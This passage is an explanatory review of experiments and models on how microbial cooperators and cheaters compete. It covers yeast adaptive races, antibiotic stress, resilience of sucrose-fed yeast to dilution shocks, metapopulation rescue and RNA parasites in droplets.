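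The researchers then grew mixtures for about 40 generations in a medium to which neither type had yet adapted. Cheaters that started at 0.1% or less now declined, while those that started out common still increased. Morgan and colleagues' explanation is that useful mutations are more likely to arise in the larger group, so cooperation can hitchhike with them when cooperators are far more numerous. A virus that attacked the bacteria put the cheaters at a further disadvantage, as expected if the more numerous cooperators evolved resistance sooner. But the cheaters declined only when cooperators outnumbered them by about a thousand to one, whereas the yeast cooperators had an even chance at one to one. Morgan and colleagues didn't identify the mutations, so the evidence for hitchhiking is less direct than in the yeast.

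Waite suggests that an adaptive race might also partly explain why some *Myxococcus* mixtures died out while others lost their cheaters. Chance survival among the last few spores could have had the same effect. Researchers could test for a race by checking whether the surviving cooperators had become better at beating the original cheater.

Cooperators that win keep growing and can colonize new places, while cheaters that win destroy their own food supply, and the better their mutation, the faster they do it. Someone who looked only at the cultures still alive at the end would therefore get the impression that natural selection had always favored cooperation, even though cheaters had won about half the races.

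### Antibiotics can help either side

Scarce lysine was an unusual stress because the cooperation itself caused it. Sarah Hammarlund and Katie Dickinson, in Ben Kerr's laboratory, tested whether an unrelated stress could also trigger a race, in an experiment with *P. aeruginosa* that Waite describes as preliminary.

The researchers used cheaters that lacked two quorum-sensing receptors and had an advantage of about 17% over normal cells. They mixed cheaters and cooperators at a ratio of three to one and divided the mixture among the small wells of a plate, with or without the antibiotic streptomycin. Every 48 hours they mixed the contents of all the wells together and filled a new plate. Cheaters took over without the antibiotic, but with it cooperators rose to a high share and kept it through all four transfers.

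The first rise was probably due mostly to isolation rather than adaptation. The dose killed so many cells that on average fewer than one per well survived. A surviving cooperator could make protease and multiply, but a cheater alone in its well could not. Waite and Shou had deliberately excluded this kind of protection from the yeast experiment.

Isolation can't explain the later transfers as easily, because mixing put cheaters back among cooperators once cells had multiplied. Waite suggests that the cooperators' early growth gave them more opportunities to mutate. Antibiotic resistance often slows growth, and some of the new mutations might have made up for that. The researchers had not yet sequenced the bacteria to look for such mutations.

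According to Waite's discussion, the bacteria grew on casein, but the methods list casamino acids, which are casein already broken down. Cheaters can absorb these without protease. If the methods are correct, it isn't clear why isolated cheaters would have starved, and the experiment provides much less evidence about cooperation.

*The evolution of cooperation by the Hankshaw effect* (Hammarlund, Connelly and colleagues, 2016) later modeled how cooperation can hitchhike on a population's adaptation to stress. In the model, clusters of cooperators grow larger and so have more chances to acquire the mutations they need.

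A milder antibiotic treatment had the opposite effect in the same species. In *Antibiotic Stress Selects Against Cooperation in the Pathogenic Bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Vasse, Noble and colleagues (2017) mixed siderophore producers with non-producers and added gentamicin at doses too low to wipe them out. The non-producers' share of the population grew in every mixture, and it grew more with the antibiotic than without. At the two higher doses, it often exceeded 90% within 48 hours.

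Vasse and colleagues think that making siderophores uses up resources a cell needs to withstand the drug. If so, the stress put cooperators at a greater disadvantage, which makes Waite's condition harder to meet. Resistant cells also never exceeded 10% of the population, so no resistance mutation spread far enough to make cooperators more common along with it. The two experiments used different drugs and different public goods, but the dose may have mattered most. The streptomycin left a few survivors in separate wells, while the gentamicin left large mixed populations in which cheaters could keep exploiting producers.

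### The next cheater

Cheaters can arise again in a culture that has lost them, because a cooperator becomes a cheater if it just loses the ability to release adenine. The new cheater inherits all the adaptations of its cooperating ancestors, so the adaptations that helped cooperators outcompete the earlier cheaters give them no advantage over the new one.

Waite and Shou tested whether cooperators could win again under these conditions. They engineered matching pairs of cooperators and cheaters from two evolved cooperators with shortened versions of *ECM21*. They then mixed these pairs 1:1 with ancestral partners and followed 17 cultures for up to about 2,000 hours. Cooperators won in 11, cheaters won in four and the other two remained undecided. Further useful mutations must therefore still have been available.

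Cooperators did worse than expected in this experiment's unadapted control pairs, winning only two of 12 cultures. If the odds had been even, two or fewer wins would occur about 2% of the time. This may have been chance, or the antibiotic-resistance genes that the researchers used to tell the strains apart may have affected growth. Either way, the nearly even result in the first 64 cultures isn't necessarily a fixed property of the system.

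A cheater that arises naturally would also start as a single cell, which makes it unlikely to acquire the next useful mutation first. With only a 1.8% advantage, its descendants would need about 1,100 generations, or about a year and a half at 12 hours per generation, to grow from one in a million to half of the lysine-needing cells. Waite describes the race as giving cooperators time in which they might evolve a more dependable defense, such as recognizing their partners.

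The races end if the environment stays the same, because the largest improvements tend to come first. Momeni and colleagues saw this in the same yeast when they started eight well-mixed cultures with cooperators and cheaters that already carried a useful *RSP5* mutation. The ratios of cooperators to cheaters changed unpredictably at first, as they would during further races, but settled into steady trends after about 250 hours. The researchers revived two cultures in which cheaters were slowly gaining, and the cheaters continued to gain. This shows that cooperators can run out of ways to catch up, but not how often cheaters prevail after the races end, because the researchers chose cultures where cheaters were already gaining. When they grew the same evolved strains undisturbed on a solid surface, cooperators gained instead, because they ended up next to more partners than the cheaters did.

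A change in temperature or salt could make a new set of mutations useful and restart the race, giving cheaters another chance to win. If cheaters made up 1% of the competing cells at the start of every race, and each side's chance of winning equaled its starting share, cooperators would win 99% of the time. But they would have only about a 37% chance of winning 100 races in a row, as they would need to for an isolated population to survive.

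Stress may also kill the population before either side adapts. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* models yeast that cooperate to digest sucrose and finds that evolutionary rescue becomes extremely unlikely when cheaters are present. In the model, both types grow more slowly once the number of cooperators falls below a critical level, so even a well-adapted mutant may have too few cooperators around it. Real yeast fed on sucrose can do better. Cooperators adapted more successfully than cheaters in all six lines in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, apparently by taking up more of the sugar they had released.

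## Yeast on sucrose: cheaters take over, and the population survives until a shock

Cheaters can also take over a population without killing it. The clearest example is baker's yeast grown on sucrose (table sugar). Cheaters came to make up more than 90% of the cells, yet the cultures stayed about as dense as cultures without cheaters. The cultures with cheaters had become more fragile, but this showed only when conditions suddenly got worse.

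Yeast grows best on glucose and fructose, the two simple sugars that make up sucrose. Cells with a working *SUC2* gene, called cooperators, make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose just outside the cell membrane. Each cooperator captures only about 1% of the simple sugars it produces, and the rest diffuse away. In a sparse culture, the escaped sugar is too dilute to support much growth, so cooperators grow slowly on the share they keep, and cheaters, which lack *SUC2*, grow even more slowly. In a dense culture, both types have plenty of sugar, and cheaters grow faster because they don't make the enzyme. The two types can coexist because too many cheaters thin the culture, which favors cooperators until the culture recovers and cheaters regain the advantage.

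### A boundary between recovery and collapse

In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) grew mixtures of the two types in small wells and diluted them 667-fold into fresh medium every day. The strains carried different fluorescent proteins, so the researchers could count each type. When they plotted density and the cooperators' share separately against time, both seemed to change erratically. The pattern became clear when they plotted density against the cooperators' share, so that each culture traced a path from day to day.

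Sanchez and Gore followed 60 cultures with different starting points for five days. Some spiralled toward a steady state of 57,800 cells per microlitre, only 8.6% of them cooperators. The others died out. A boundary on the plot, which they call a separatrix, divided the two groups.

Cultures of cooperators alone settled at 59,600 cells per microlitre. The cheaters' takeover therefore lowered density by about 3%, less than the measurement error. Cheaters may even increase the output of a sucrose-fed culture. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of the two can do better than cooperators alone.

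The boundary depends mainly on the number of cooperators, since they supply the sugar. In Sanchez and Gore's model, the boundary at 667-fold dilution is about 440 cooperators per microlitre, counted at the end of the day. A culture with 1,000 cells per microlitre would need about 44% cooperators to survive, while one with 10,000 would need only about 4%.

Growth rates explain why there is a minimum. *Dynamics of a Producer-Freeloader Ecosystem on the Brink of Collapse* (Chen, Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) used the same strains and a similar model, in which cooperators double every 2.2 hours and cheaters every 2.4 hours while there are fewer than about 276 cooperators per microlitre. Above that threshold, sugar is plentiful, and the doubling times fall to 1.5 hours for cooperators and 1.4 hours for cheaters.

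After an initial lag, the cells have about 20 hours a day to grow. At the slow rates, cooperators multiply about 575-fold in that time and cheaters about 357-fold. Neither increase makes up for a 667-fold dilution, so the culture shrinks unless cooperators reach the threshold early enough to allow some fast growth before the next dilution.

Suppose a culture ends one day with 100 cooperators and 100 cheaters per microlitre. At the slow rates, it would have about 48 cooperators and 4 cheaters per microlitre five days later. The cooperators' share would have risen from 50% to 92% while the culture lost about three-quarters of its cells. Sanchez and Gore also saw the cooperators' share rise in their dying cultures, whereas in the worked example in the first section the cheaters' share kept rising as the culture died. A growing proportion of cooperators therefore doesn't mean that a population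 is recovering.

The mixed steady state is well clear of the boundary, with about 5,000 cooperators per microlitre, 11 times the minimum. Sanchez and Gore inferred from their plot that an established culture of cooperators would survive an invasion by cheaters at this dilution and spiral to the mixed steady state. This prediction covers only the two strains they used, and new mutations could change the balance over a longer period, as they apparently did within eight days in one of the *P. aeruginosa* chemostats.

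### The same density with less resilience

A culture of cooperators alone has about 135 times the minimum number of cooperators, compared with 11 times in the mixed steady state. Daily density measurements don't show this difference. At the model's growth rates, a pure culture takes less than four hours to reach the threshold where sugar is plentiful, while a mixed culture takes nearly 12. Both can still grow dense before the next dilution, but the mixed culture has much less time to spare.

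Sanchez and Gore diluted both kinds of culture 32,000-fold on a single day, then returned to the normal daily dilution of 667-fold. All six pure cultures recovered, and all six mixed cultures died out. In a separate test, they raised the daily dilution to 1,739-fold and kept it there. All six pure cultures survived, but only one of the six mixed cultures did.

The boundary accounts for both results. The table converts it into the number of cooperators in a 200-microlitre well just after dilution.

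| Dilution | Cooperators needed | In a pure culture | In a mixed culture | Cultures that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667-fold every day | 130 | 17,900 | 1,490 | Both kinds persisted |
| 32,000-fold for one day | 130 | 370 | 31 | 6 of 6 pure, 0 of 6 mixed |
| 1,739-fold from then on | 1,070 | 6,850 | 570 | 6 of 6 pure, 1 of 6 mixed |

After the one-day shock, a mixed well still held about 360 cells, almost as many as a pure one. But about 330 of them were cheaters, and the 31 cooperators were too few to make the sugar plentiful before the next dilution.

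The lasting change increased dilution only 2.6-fold, but it raised the required number of cooperators eightfold. At 667-fold dilution, cooperators growing at the slow rate can almost replace the cells lost to dilution, so they need only about an hour of fast growth each day. At 1,739-fold they need nearly eight hours, so they must start with many more cells to reach the threshold in time. The figure of 1,070 assumes no cheaters. The requirement is higher in a dense mixture, because cheaters compete for the same sugar and other nutrients. The mixed cultures had only about half of 1,070. The one survivor may have happened to have more cooperators than the others when the change came.

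These minimums come from a model, but the explanation doesn't depend on their exact values. Sanches, Kuraoka and colleagues (2017), in *A phenomenological analysis of eco-evolutionary coupling under dilution*, reanalysed the data and put the boundary for pure cooperators at 516 cells per microlitre instead of 440. With that boundary, a well would need about 155 cooperators after the one-day shock, which is still between the 31 in a mixed culture and the 370 in a pure one.

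Sanchez and Gore repeated the one-day shock at ten strengths to measure resilience, the largest disturbance from which a population can recover. Mixed cultures could withstand shocks only about one-fifth as large as pure cultures could. A calculation based only on the number of cooperators gives one-twelfth, so it overstates the overall loss of resilience, although it does predict which cultures survived the 32,000-fold shock. The researchers expect sudden changes in temperature, sugar concentration or acidity to have similar effects, but they tested only dilution.

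The speed of the change also mattered. All six mixed cultures survived when Sanchez and Gore raised the dilution to 1,333-fold and then, ten days later, to 1,739-fold. Mixed cultures also survived a more gradual increase. If speed made no difference, a gap as large as that between one survivor in six and six in six would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

In the model, the original mixture is still on the survival side of the boundary at 1,333-fold dilution. The stronger dilution keeps the culture sparse for more of each day, which favors cooperators, so their share of the cells grows. By the second increase, the culture has enough cooperators to survive it. A sudden increase to 1,739-fold puts the culture on the collapse side of the boundary before its composition can change. Adaptation here required only time for existing cooperators to become more common, not a new mutation.

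### Warning signs near the brink

Chen and colleagues tested whether mixed cultures show warning signs before steadily harsher conditions destroy them. They grew about 20 cultures at each of six dilutions, from 333-fold to 2,000-fold, for nine days. The tipping point was around 2,000-fold, where two cultures were clearly dying. In a separate experiment, every culture died at 2,200-fold or more.

As conditions got worse, the number of cooperators in the surviving cultures rose and was highest close to the tipping point. The number of cheaters fell, which left the cooperators with less competition. Someone monitoring only the cooperators would have thought the population was doing better just before it collapsed.

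Theory predicts another sign, called critical slowing down: near a tipping point, a population takes longer to recover from small disturbances. To look for it, Chen and colleagues tracked 30 cultures at each of eight dilutions and fitted equations to their spirals. After *n* days, a small departure of either type from its steady number is proportional to

*r*ⁿ cos(θ*n* + φ)

Here *r* is the fraction of the disturbance that remains after each day, θ is the angle the spiral turns in a day, and φ sets its starting point. The culture recovers faster when *r* is smaller and doesn't recover if *r* reaches 1.

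In one set of cultures diluted 1,333-fold a day, *r* was 0.83 and θ was 39 degrees, so a disturbance halved in just under four days and the spiral completed a turn in about nine. Across the eight dilutions, *r* increased substantially as conditions got harsher, reaching 0.88 at 1,600-fold. That last value is uncertain because it drops to 0.80 if the analysis treats every path as a spiral.

Chen and colleagues also compared the mixed cultures with an earlier experiment on cooperators alone.

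| Possible warning sign | Cooperators alone | Cooperators with cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cooperators | Yes | No, their number rose |
| More variation between replicate cultures | Yes | Yes, in both types |
| Slower return of one type's numbers after a disturbance | Yes | No clear trend |
| Stronger correlation between one day's numbers and the next | Yes | No clear trend |

The last two signs failed at least partly because the numbers oscillate. When one type's numbers move back toward normal, this may be a real recovery or the next turn of the spiral. To tell them apart, researchers would have to watch several turns, but each takes about nine days and the experiments lasted only one or two weeks. Oscillation also limits the correlation between successive days. Near the tipping point, this correlation approaches 1 in a population that doesn't oscillate, but in a spiral it approaches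 *r* cos θ, which can't exceed 0.78 if θ is 39 degrees.

Variation between cultures was a more reliable sign, but measuring it took about 20 replicate populations under the same conditions, and these are rarely available outside a laboratory. Some collapses may also come without the usual signs, as *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) found in fairly simple ecological models. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded from lake data that early warning signals have limited use in lakes.

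Even if signs of slowing were reliable, researchers could use them only to anticipate a gradual approach to the tipping point, not a sudden 32,000-fold dilution. To judge whether a culture would survive such a dilution, they would need to know how far its cooperators exceeded the minimum.

### Whether making invertase is cooperation

Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, argue that calling these yeast cooperators and cheaters is misleading. The terms suggest, as evolutionary game theory predicts, that cheaters will displace cooperators in a well-mixed population. But the field's most widely used equation, the replicator equation, assumes that the types would grow equally well if they didn't affect one another. Yeast on sucrose doesn't meet this condition, because cells that make invertase keep 1% of the sugar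 and so grow better alone than cells that don't make it. Tarnita and Traulsen argue that the coexistence of the two types is puzzling only under a theory that doesn't fit them.

In one numerical example, one type does worse than the other in every kind of encounter. That type would die out if both grew equally well on their own, but the two coexist if it grows more than 25% faster on its own.

Sanches and colleagues had already found something similar when they modeled the yeast data. Their model has no mixed steady state if the two types have the same intrinsic growth rate. If the rates differ, cheating is the better strategy just above 57,800 cells per microlitre, and making invertase is better just below it. The same two strains can therefore face a social dilemma at one density but not at a slightly lower one.

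The size of the makers' own advantage is much less certain. In Chen and colleagues' model, makers grow about 8% faster than non-makers when sugar is scarce, whereas in Sanches and colleagues' model, their intrinsic growth rate is 92 times as high. Both models reproduce the spirals and the boundary, so these patterns show that makers have an advantage at low density but not how large it is.

The objection doesn't affect the results of the shocks, which depend on how many cells of each type survived, whatever we call them. The non-makers also meet both parts of West and Griffin's test for cheating, because they grow worse than makers when alone and better than makers in dense mixtures. Tarnita and Traulsen base their objection on the first of these differences.

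The yeast cultures survived because making invertase benefits the maker directly, and this benefit matters most when makers are scarce. Their survival therefore doesn't show that a population can withstand cheaters when producers get nothing extra from what they make. In Schuster and colleagues' model of the chemostat, producers get no such benefit, and even one cheater eventually destroys the population.

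A different kind of non-maker can remove the conditions that let the two types coexist. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) engineered a non-maker that can take in sucrose whole and digest it inside the cell. It grows alone, but more slowly than makers. In mixtures, it outcompeted makers within a day, whether makers started at 1% or 90% of the cells.

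The makers' share fell from about 10% to 6% and then levelled off during an experiment of about 100 generations, whereas they would have disappeared if that advantage had lasted. Lindsay and colleagues tested six evolved makers, three of which came from these mixed cultures, and all six secreted more invertase than their ancestor. The extra enzyme helped the makers by releasing more sugar, which led them to produce more of the transporters that bring sugar into the cell, and by making their competitors use sugar less efficiently. These non-makers can live on sucrose by themselves, so losing the makers would not necessarily have killed the population, whereas it would have in Sanchez and Gore's cultures.

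## How collapse in separate groups can restore cooperation

Each of Sanchez and Gore's yeast cultures survived or died in isolation. In nature, a population is often a metapopulation, a set of separate groups that occasionally exchange individuals. When cheaters cause one group to collapse, cells from another can move into the empty space. Cooperators can recover this way even if cheaters outgrow them in every group, and the collapse can help them recover.

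### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100 cells each. Group A is mostly cooperators, so it has plenty of the public good and grows tenfold. Group B is mostly cheaters and doesn't grow.

| | Start | End | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 cooperators, 10 cheaters | 880 cooperators, 120 cheaters | 90% → 88% |
| Group B | 10 cooperators, 90 cheaters | 8 cooperators, 92 cheaters | 10% → 8% |
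| Both groups | 100 cooperators, 100 cheaters | 888 cooperators, 212 cheaters | 50% → 81% |

Cooperators lose two percentage points in each group, yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 81%, because group A ends up with ten-elevenths of the cells. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The Price equation separates the two influences. For groups that start at the same size,

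change in overall share = Cov(*w*, *p*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*p*)/*w̄*

Here *p* is the cooperators' starting share of a group, Δ*p* is the change in that share, *w* is the number of times the group multiplies, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov(*w*, *p*) measures how strongly a group's growth is associated with its starting share of cooperators, and E is an average over the groups. In the example, *w* is 10 for group A and 1 for group B, so *w̄* is 5.5. The first term adds 33 percentage points because the more cooperative group grew more. The second term subtracts 2 points because the cheaters' share rose within both groups.

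Cooperation can last only if something keeps making the groups different. If the groups never exchange cells, cheaters keep spreading in group A until it collapses too. If an experimenter pools all 1,100 cells and divides them evenly, both new groups start with 81% cooperators and grow equally well. Cooperators then lose ground to cheaters within each group, and no difference in growth between the groups offsets that loss.

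When only a few cells found each group, some groups can contain only cooperators by chance. If 20% of the cells are cooperators, a group with one founder has a 20% chance of containing only cooperators. With two founders the chance is 4%, and with ten it is about one in 10 million. Cheaters that crash the population can therefore make it sparse enough for groups of pure cooperators to form.

### A crash and recovery in engineered bacteria

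Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, tested this with two engineered strains of *Escherichia coli*. The public good was a signal molecule from another species' quorum-sensing system. In both strains, the molecule turned on a gene for tolerating the antibiotic gentamicin. Cooperators made the molecule constantly, while cheaters could respond to it but not make it. In mixed cultures, the cooperators' share fell over time whether they started at 50% or 10%.

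In each round, the researchers divided a population among the small wells of a plate and let it grow for 15.5 hours without gentamicin while the molecule accumulated. They then moved a tenth of each culture to medium containing the antibiotic. After another 8.5 hours, they counted the living cells of each type in every well and added up the counts, as if they had pooled the plate. They used these totals to set the density and the mix of cell types for the next round.

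The first round started with 20% cooperators and thousands of cells per well, so all the wells had nearly the same composition. The population crashed, more severely at 13 micrograms of gentamicin per millilitre than at 9.5, but the cooperators' share hardly changed. Cheaters contributed to the crash, since populations with fewer cooperators declined more at a fixed dose of 8 micrograms. The depth of the crash also depended on the doses the researchers chose.

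After the harsher crash, so few cells remained that a typical plate in the second round had 42 empty wells out of 96. Another 45 wells contained only cheaters, five contained both types, and four contained only cooperators. When gentamicin was added again, the cheaters had no molecule to protect them. In a typical cooperator-only well, the cells had made enough of the molecule for about 1,360 to survive. Four such wells give the whole plate an average density of about 283 cells per millilitre. If the cells landed in the wells at random, the round started with about four per millilitre, so the population grew roughly 70-fold and cooperators went from a small minority to nearly all of it.

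Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues calculated the figure of 283 from the composition of a representative plate and the typical results for pure cooperators and pure cheaters, each measured in 45 replicate wells. They counted the mixed wells as zero, which may understate the recovery. They also followed some actual plates through the second round, and cooperators recovered there. However, survival varied greatly between wells, and a plate had only four wells of pure cooperators, so a few failures would make a large difference. The recovered density was at most 3% of the density at the start of the first round.

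The milder dose was less favorable to cooperators because it left more cells, so more wells in the next round contained both cooperators and cheaters. Larger populations and lower doses also made it more likely that a cheater would mutate to resist gentamicin and survive without the molecule. A deep crash therefore helped cooperators by separating them from cheaters and by leaving few cheaters that could mutate. A crash a few times deeper could have left no cooperators.

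Two rounds can show a recovery but not whether it would last. For that, Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues relied on a computer model in which individuals repeatedly form random groups, receive a payoff, reproduce according to it and disperse. In a group of *i* cooperators and *j* cheaters, each cheater receives

*ri*/(*i* + *j*)

and each cooperator receives the same amount minus 1, the cost of contributing. The multiplier *r* sets how much benefit each contribution yields.

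A cheater always does better than a cooperator in the same group. But a cooperator also gets back *r*/(*i* + *j*) of its own contribution, where *i* + *j* is the group's size. If *r* is 3, it gets back 0.3 times what it contributed in a group of ten, and 1.5 times in a group of two. Groups in the model have a fixed number of places, some of them empty, so they become smaller as the population declines. Once they are small enough, cooperators get back more than they contribute, and they multiply. The groups then fill up and cheaters gain again, so the population repeatedly crashes and recovers.

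### Recovery among 144 sites

In the *E. coli* experiment, researchers divided and mixed the cells. In Waite and colleagues' 2015 simulation, cells move on their own between 144 sites, each with room for about a million cells. Cooperators release a resource that both types need. Cheaters reproduce about 11% faster at any given resource level and die more slowly. Each cooperator has a one in 10 million chance per hour of mutating into a cheater, but cheaters can't mutate back, which rules out a recovery like Phoenix's in *Myxococcus*.

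In the harshest version, every site starts with 50,000 cooperators and 50,000 cheaters. The sites are all alike, so according to the Price equation, the cooperators' share can only fall at first. The resource runs low everywhere, and in most runs the cooperators die out at every site, followed by the cheaters, after about 200 hours.

Sometimes, though, the last cheater at a site dies by chance before the last cooperator. This can happen only because the crash has reduced both types to a handful of cells. In one run it happened at a single site, where the surviving cooperators multiplied quickly once the cheaters were gone. At the other 143 sites, the cheaters outlived the cooperators and then starved. The program follows each birth and death because a model that tracked only average numbers would have predicted extinction everywhere.

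The sites that cheaters have emptied then favor cooperators. A single cooperator that arrives at one has a 41% chance of founding a lasting population, while a cheater dies because it has nothing to live on. Cheaters can use these sites only after cooperators have moved in.

The recovered site is still in danger, because a full site of a million cooperators produces a new cheater about every ten hours. Its cooperators need to settle elsewhere before cheaters ruin the site, so their survival depends on the migration rate.

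| Chance that a cell migrates, per hour | Migrants from a full site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Cooperators survived in 0 of 131 runs |
| Below 1 in a billion | Fewer than 1 per 1,000 hours | About the same as no migration |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 per 10 hours | Cooperators survived in 15 of 133 runs |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | More than 10 per hour | About the same as one well-mixed population |

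At the rate of 1 in 10 million, a full site surrounded by empty ones founds a new population about once a day. At 1 in a billion, this would take about 100 days, and new cheaters would probably destroy the site's population first. At rates above 1 in 100,000, cheaters reach recovering sites so quickly that the populations at all the sites grow and collapse together.

The timing of collapses matters for the same reason, since no cooperators are left to refill empty sites if every site crashes at once. When half the sites started empty, cooperation survived more often if the occupied sites started with equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters than if they started with cooperators alone. Pure cooperators quickly filled all the sites, new cheaters arose by mutation and increased slowly at all of them, and the sites then collapsed at about the same time. With cheaters present from the start,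 the occupied sites crashed early, while the sites that migrants had reached crashed at various other times. When every site started full, pure cooperators did better than the mixture, because mutation produced the first cheaters at different times in different places.

Halving the rate at which cooperators released the resource also greatly improved their survival, apparently because a plentiful supply feeds cheaters too. Cutting the rate to an eighth eliminated cooperation because a lone cooperator could no longer start a population at an empty site.

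Scarcity gave cooperators another way to recover, through mutants that grow well on very little of the resource. Such mutants also decided the adaptive race in yeast, but here their rarity matters more than which type gets the better mutation. When Waite and colleagues added one mutant cooperator and one mutant cheater to each simulated site, cooperation survived more often. Once the resource ran low, the mutants outgrew all other cells, so the future of a site with 100,000 cells depended on two of them. Among 144 sites, the mutant cheater was almost certain to die out before the mutant cooperator in at least one. Adding 100 mutants of each type to every site didn't help, because chance rarely eliminates 100 cells. Mutants that arose at a moderate rate during the simulation also improved survival, provided cheaters were present from the beginning.

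Cooperation remained at risk even in the runs where it survived. Cheaters kept destroying sites while cooperators escaped to others. These swings became smaller but continued until the end of the runs, most of which lasted more than two years of simulated time.

In the harshest version, cooperators survived in only 15 of 133 runs (about 11%), even at a suitable migration rate. This percentage tells us little about survival in nature, because Waite and colleagues deliberately made conditions hard for cooperators, for example by sending migrants to random sites instead of nearby ones and by using a release rate that was higher than the best one. The comparison with the runs without migration is more informative. Cooperators survived in none of those 131 runs, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

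### Parasitic RNA in droplets

Cheating can also occur among molecules outside cells. In some experiments on the origin of life, an enzyme repeatedly copies RNA molecules. Copying errors produce shorter molecules that have lost their useful part, and the enzyme copies these faster because they are short. Researchers call them parasites.

Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, started with an RNA that contained a ribozyme, a stretch of RNA that speeds up a chemical reaction. This ribozyme cut another molecule, making it glow. In each round they let the RNA multiply for three hours, then started the next round with a small, fixed amount of the product. They ran the experiment in an undivided liquid and in about a million droplets surrounded by oil, with an average of 0.4 RNA molecules per droplet at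 the start. After each round they broke up the droplets and mixed the RNA, so the groups were temporary.

| Treatment | RNA with a working ribozyme |
|---|---|
| Undivided liquid | Gone by round 4 |
| Droplets, all pooled | Almost gone by round 7 |
| Droplets, only the glowing ones pooled | Still abundant in round 9 |

Temporary droplets by themselves only delayed the parasites' takeover. By round 9, fewer than 0.05% of the droplets with copied RNA contained working ribozymes, down from more than 87% in the first round. When a machine kept only the droplets that glowed, the share was still above 86%.

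Sorting was necessary because the researchers supplied the copying enzyme. A parasite alone in a droplet multiplied very well, so without the sorting machine, droplets with ribozymes would have added no more RNA to the pool than droplets with only parasites. Sorting was unnecessary in the gentamicin experiment because populations in wells without cooperators died.

With sorting, the ribozymes could even recover. Matsumura and colleagues mixed one part functional RNA with four parts of a parasite that multiplied 1.46 times as fast, and within three rounds the functional RNA rose from 19% to 92%. Smaller groups helped here too. In round 9 of one experiment, functional RNA made up 83% of the RNA when droplets started with an average of 0.6 molecules, but only 28% when they started with an average of 6.9.

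Sorting never eliminated the parasites, but according to the team's model it changed which ones did best. Without sorting, the fastest parasite outcompeted the others, at 1.6 times the speed of the functional RNA, while the most common parasite with sorting was only 1.18 times as fast. A faster one would overrun its droplet and leave too few ribozymes to make the droplet glow, so the droplet would be discarded.

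### Longer runs, with and without extinction

Sorting isn't necessary if the parasites depend on the functional RNA for copying. In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) used a "host" RNA about 2,000 bases long that carried the gene for the copying enzyme. They also supplied the machinery to make the enzyme from that gene. The parasites, about 220 bases long, had lost the gene, so they were obligate cheaters. Every five hours the researchers replaced four-fifths of the mixture with fresh material.

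In undivided liquid, parasites appeared within ten hours and became about 100 times as common as hosts. Both then declined until the researchers could no longer detect them, and neither returned in five further rounds. In droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre wide, hosts and parasites also crashed, but after 45 hours they began to increase again and continued to rise and fall.

Hosts could recover because low parasite numbers left most droplets free of parasites. At a low point, even with 100 parasites for every host, a droplet contained only 0.25 parasites on average. A host therefore had an e^(−0.25), or 78%, chance of landing in a droplet without parasites, where it could multiply undisturbed. With ten times as many parasites in the mixture, the chance would have been 8%, and with 100 times as many, practically zero. Hosts could therefore recover only after the parasites had crashed.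 Droplets also kept the enzyme close to the host that made it. In undivided liquid at these low concentrations, the enzyme was so dilute that it rarely came into contact with any RNA.

After 43 rounds, the hosts had evolved an enzyme that rarely copied the parasites. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues extended the same run to 120 rounds in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020). When copied alongside an early parasite, the original host less than doubled while the parasite multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold alongside the same parasite. But a new parasite about 1,000 bases long had appeared by then, and another of about 500 bases followed by round 115. Both descended from the evolved hosts and kept more of the host sequence than the early parasites did.

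In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) found that competition had become calmer by round 240, after 1,200 hours, with three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisting fairly steadily for about 50 rounds. One host's enzyme copied all five. Two further runs that branched off from round 76 also led to several coexisting lineages, so the result was probably not just luck. When the team started again with one clone of each lineage, one of the hosts soon disappeared, but the other four types lasted at least 22 rounds.

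*Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* describes a newer run that ended very differently. Yukawa and colleagues moved some of the RNA from the earlier experiments into an automatic reactor and kept it going for 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations. The RNA lost its diversity and, in the later stages, often went extinct. The reactor still used droplets, but it diluted and stirred them more often than in the earlier five-hour cycle.

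AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) emphasizes the mixing, which would fit the failure of cooperation at high migration rates in the simulation. In tests of individual RNAs, however, the team traced the loss of diversity mainly to faster dilution, which gave the RNA less time to multiply before fresh material replaced it. The extinctions seem to have come from especially competitive parasites and from hosts that had become worse at multiplying. Small populations may have contributed to the hosts' decline, since harmful mutations can spread by chance more easily when there are few molecules. The reactor changed mixing and dilution together, so the run can't show how much each contributed. It does show that coexistence for hundreds of generations in droplets doesn't guarantee survival under a different schedule of mixing and dilution.

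### Swarms that spread until they couldn't

Spreading over a surface can also favor cheaters. *P. aeruginosa* can swarm across a plate by secreting a surfactant, a slippery substance that helps the whole colony expand toward fresh food. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The collapse of cooperation during range expansion of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, put the bacteria through repeated cycles of expansion on solid medium and grew others in well-mixed liquid for comparison. Cheaters invaded on the solid medium but not in the liquid, the opposite of what most biologists would have predicted.

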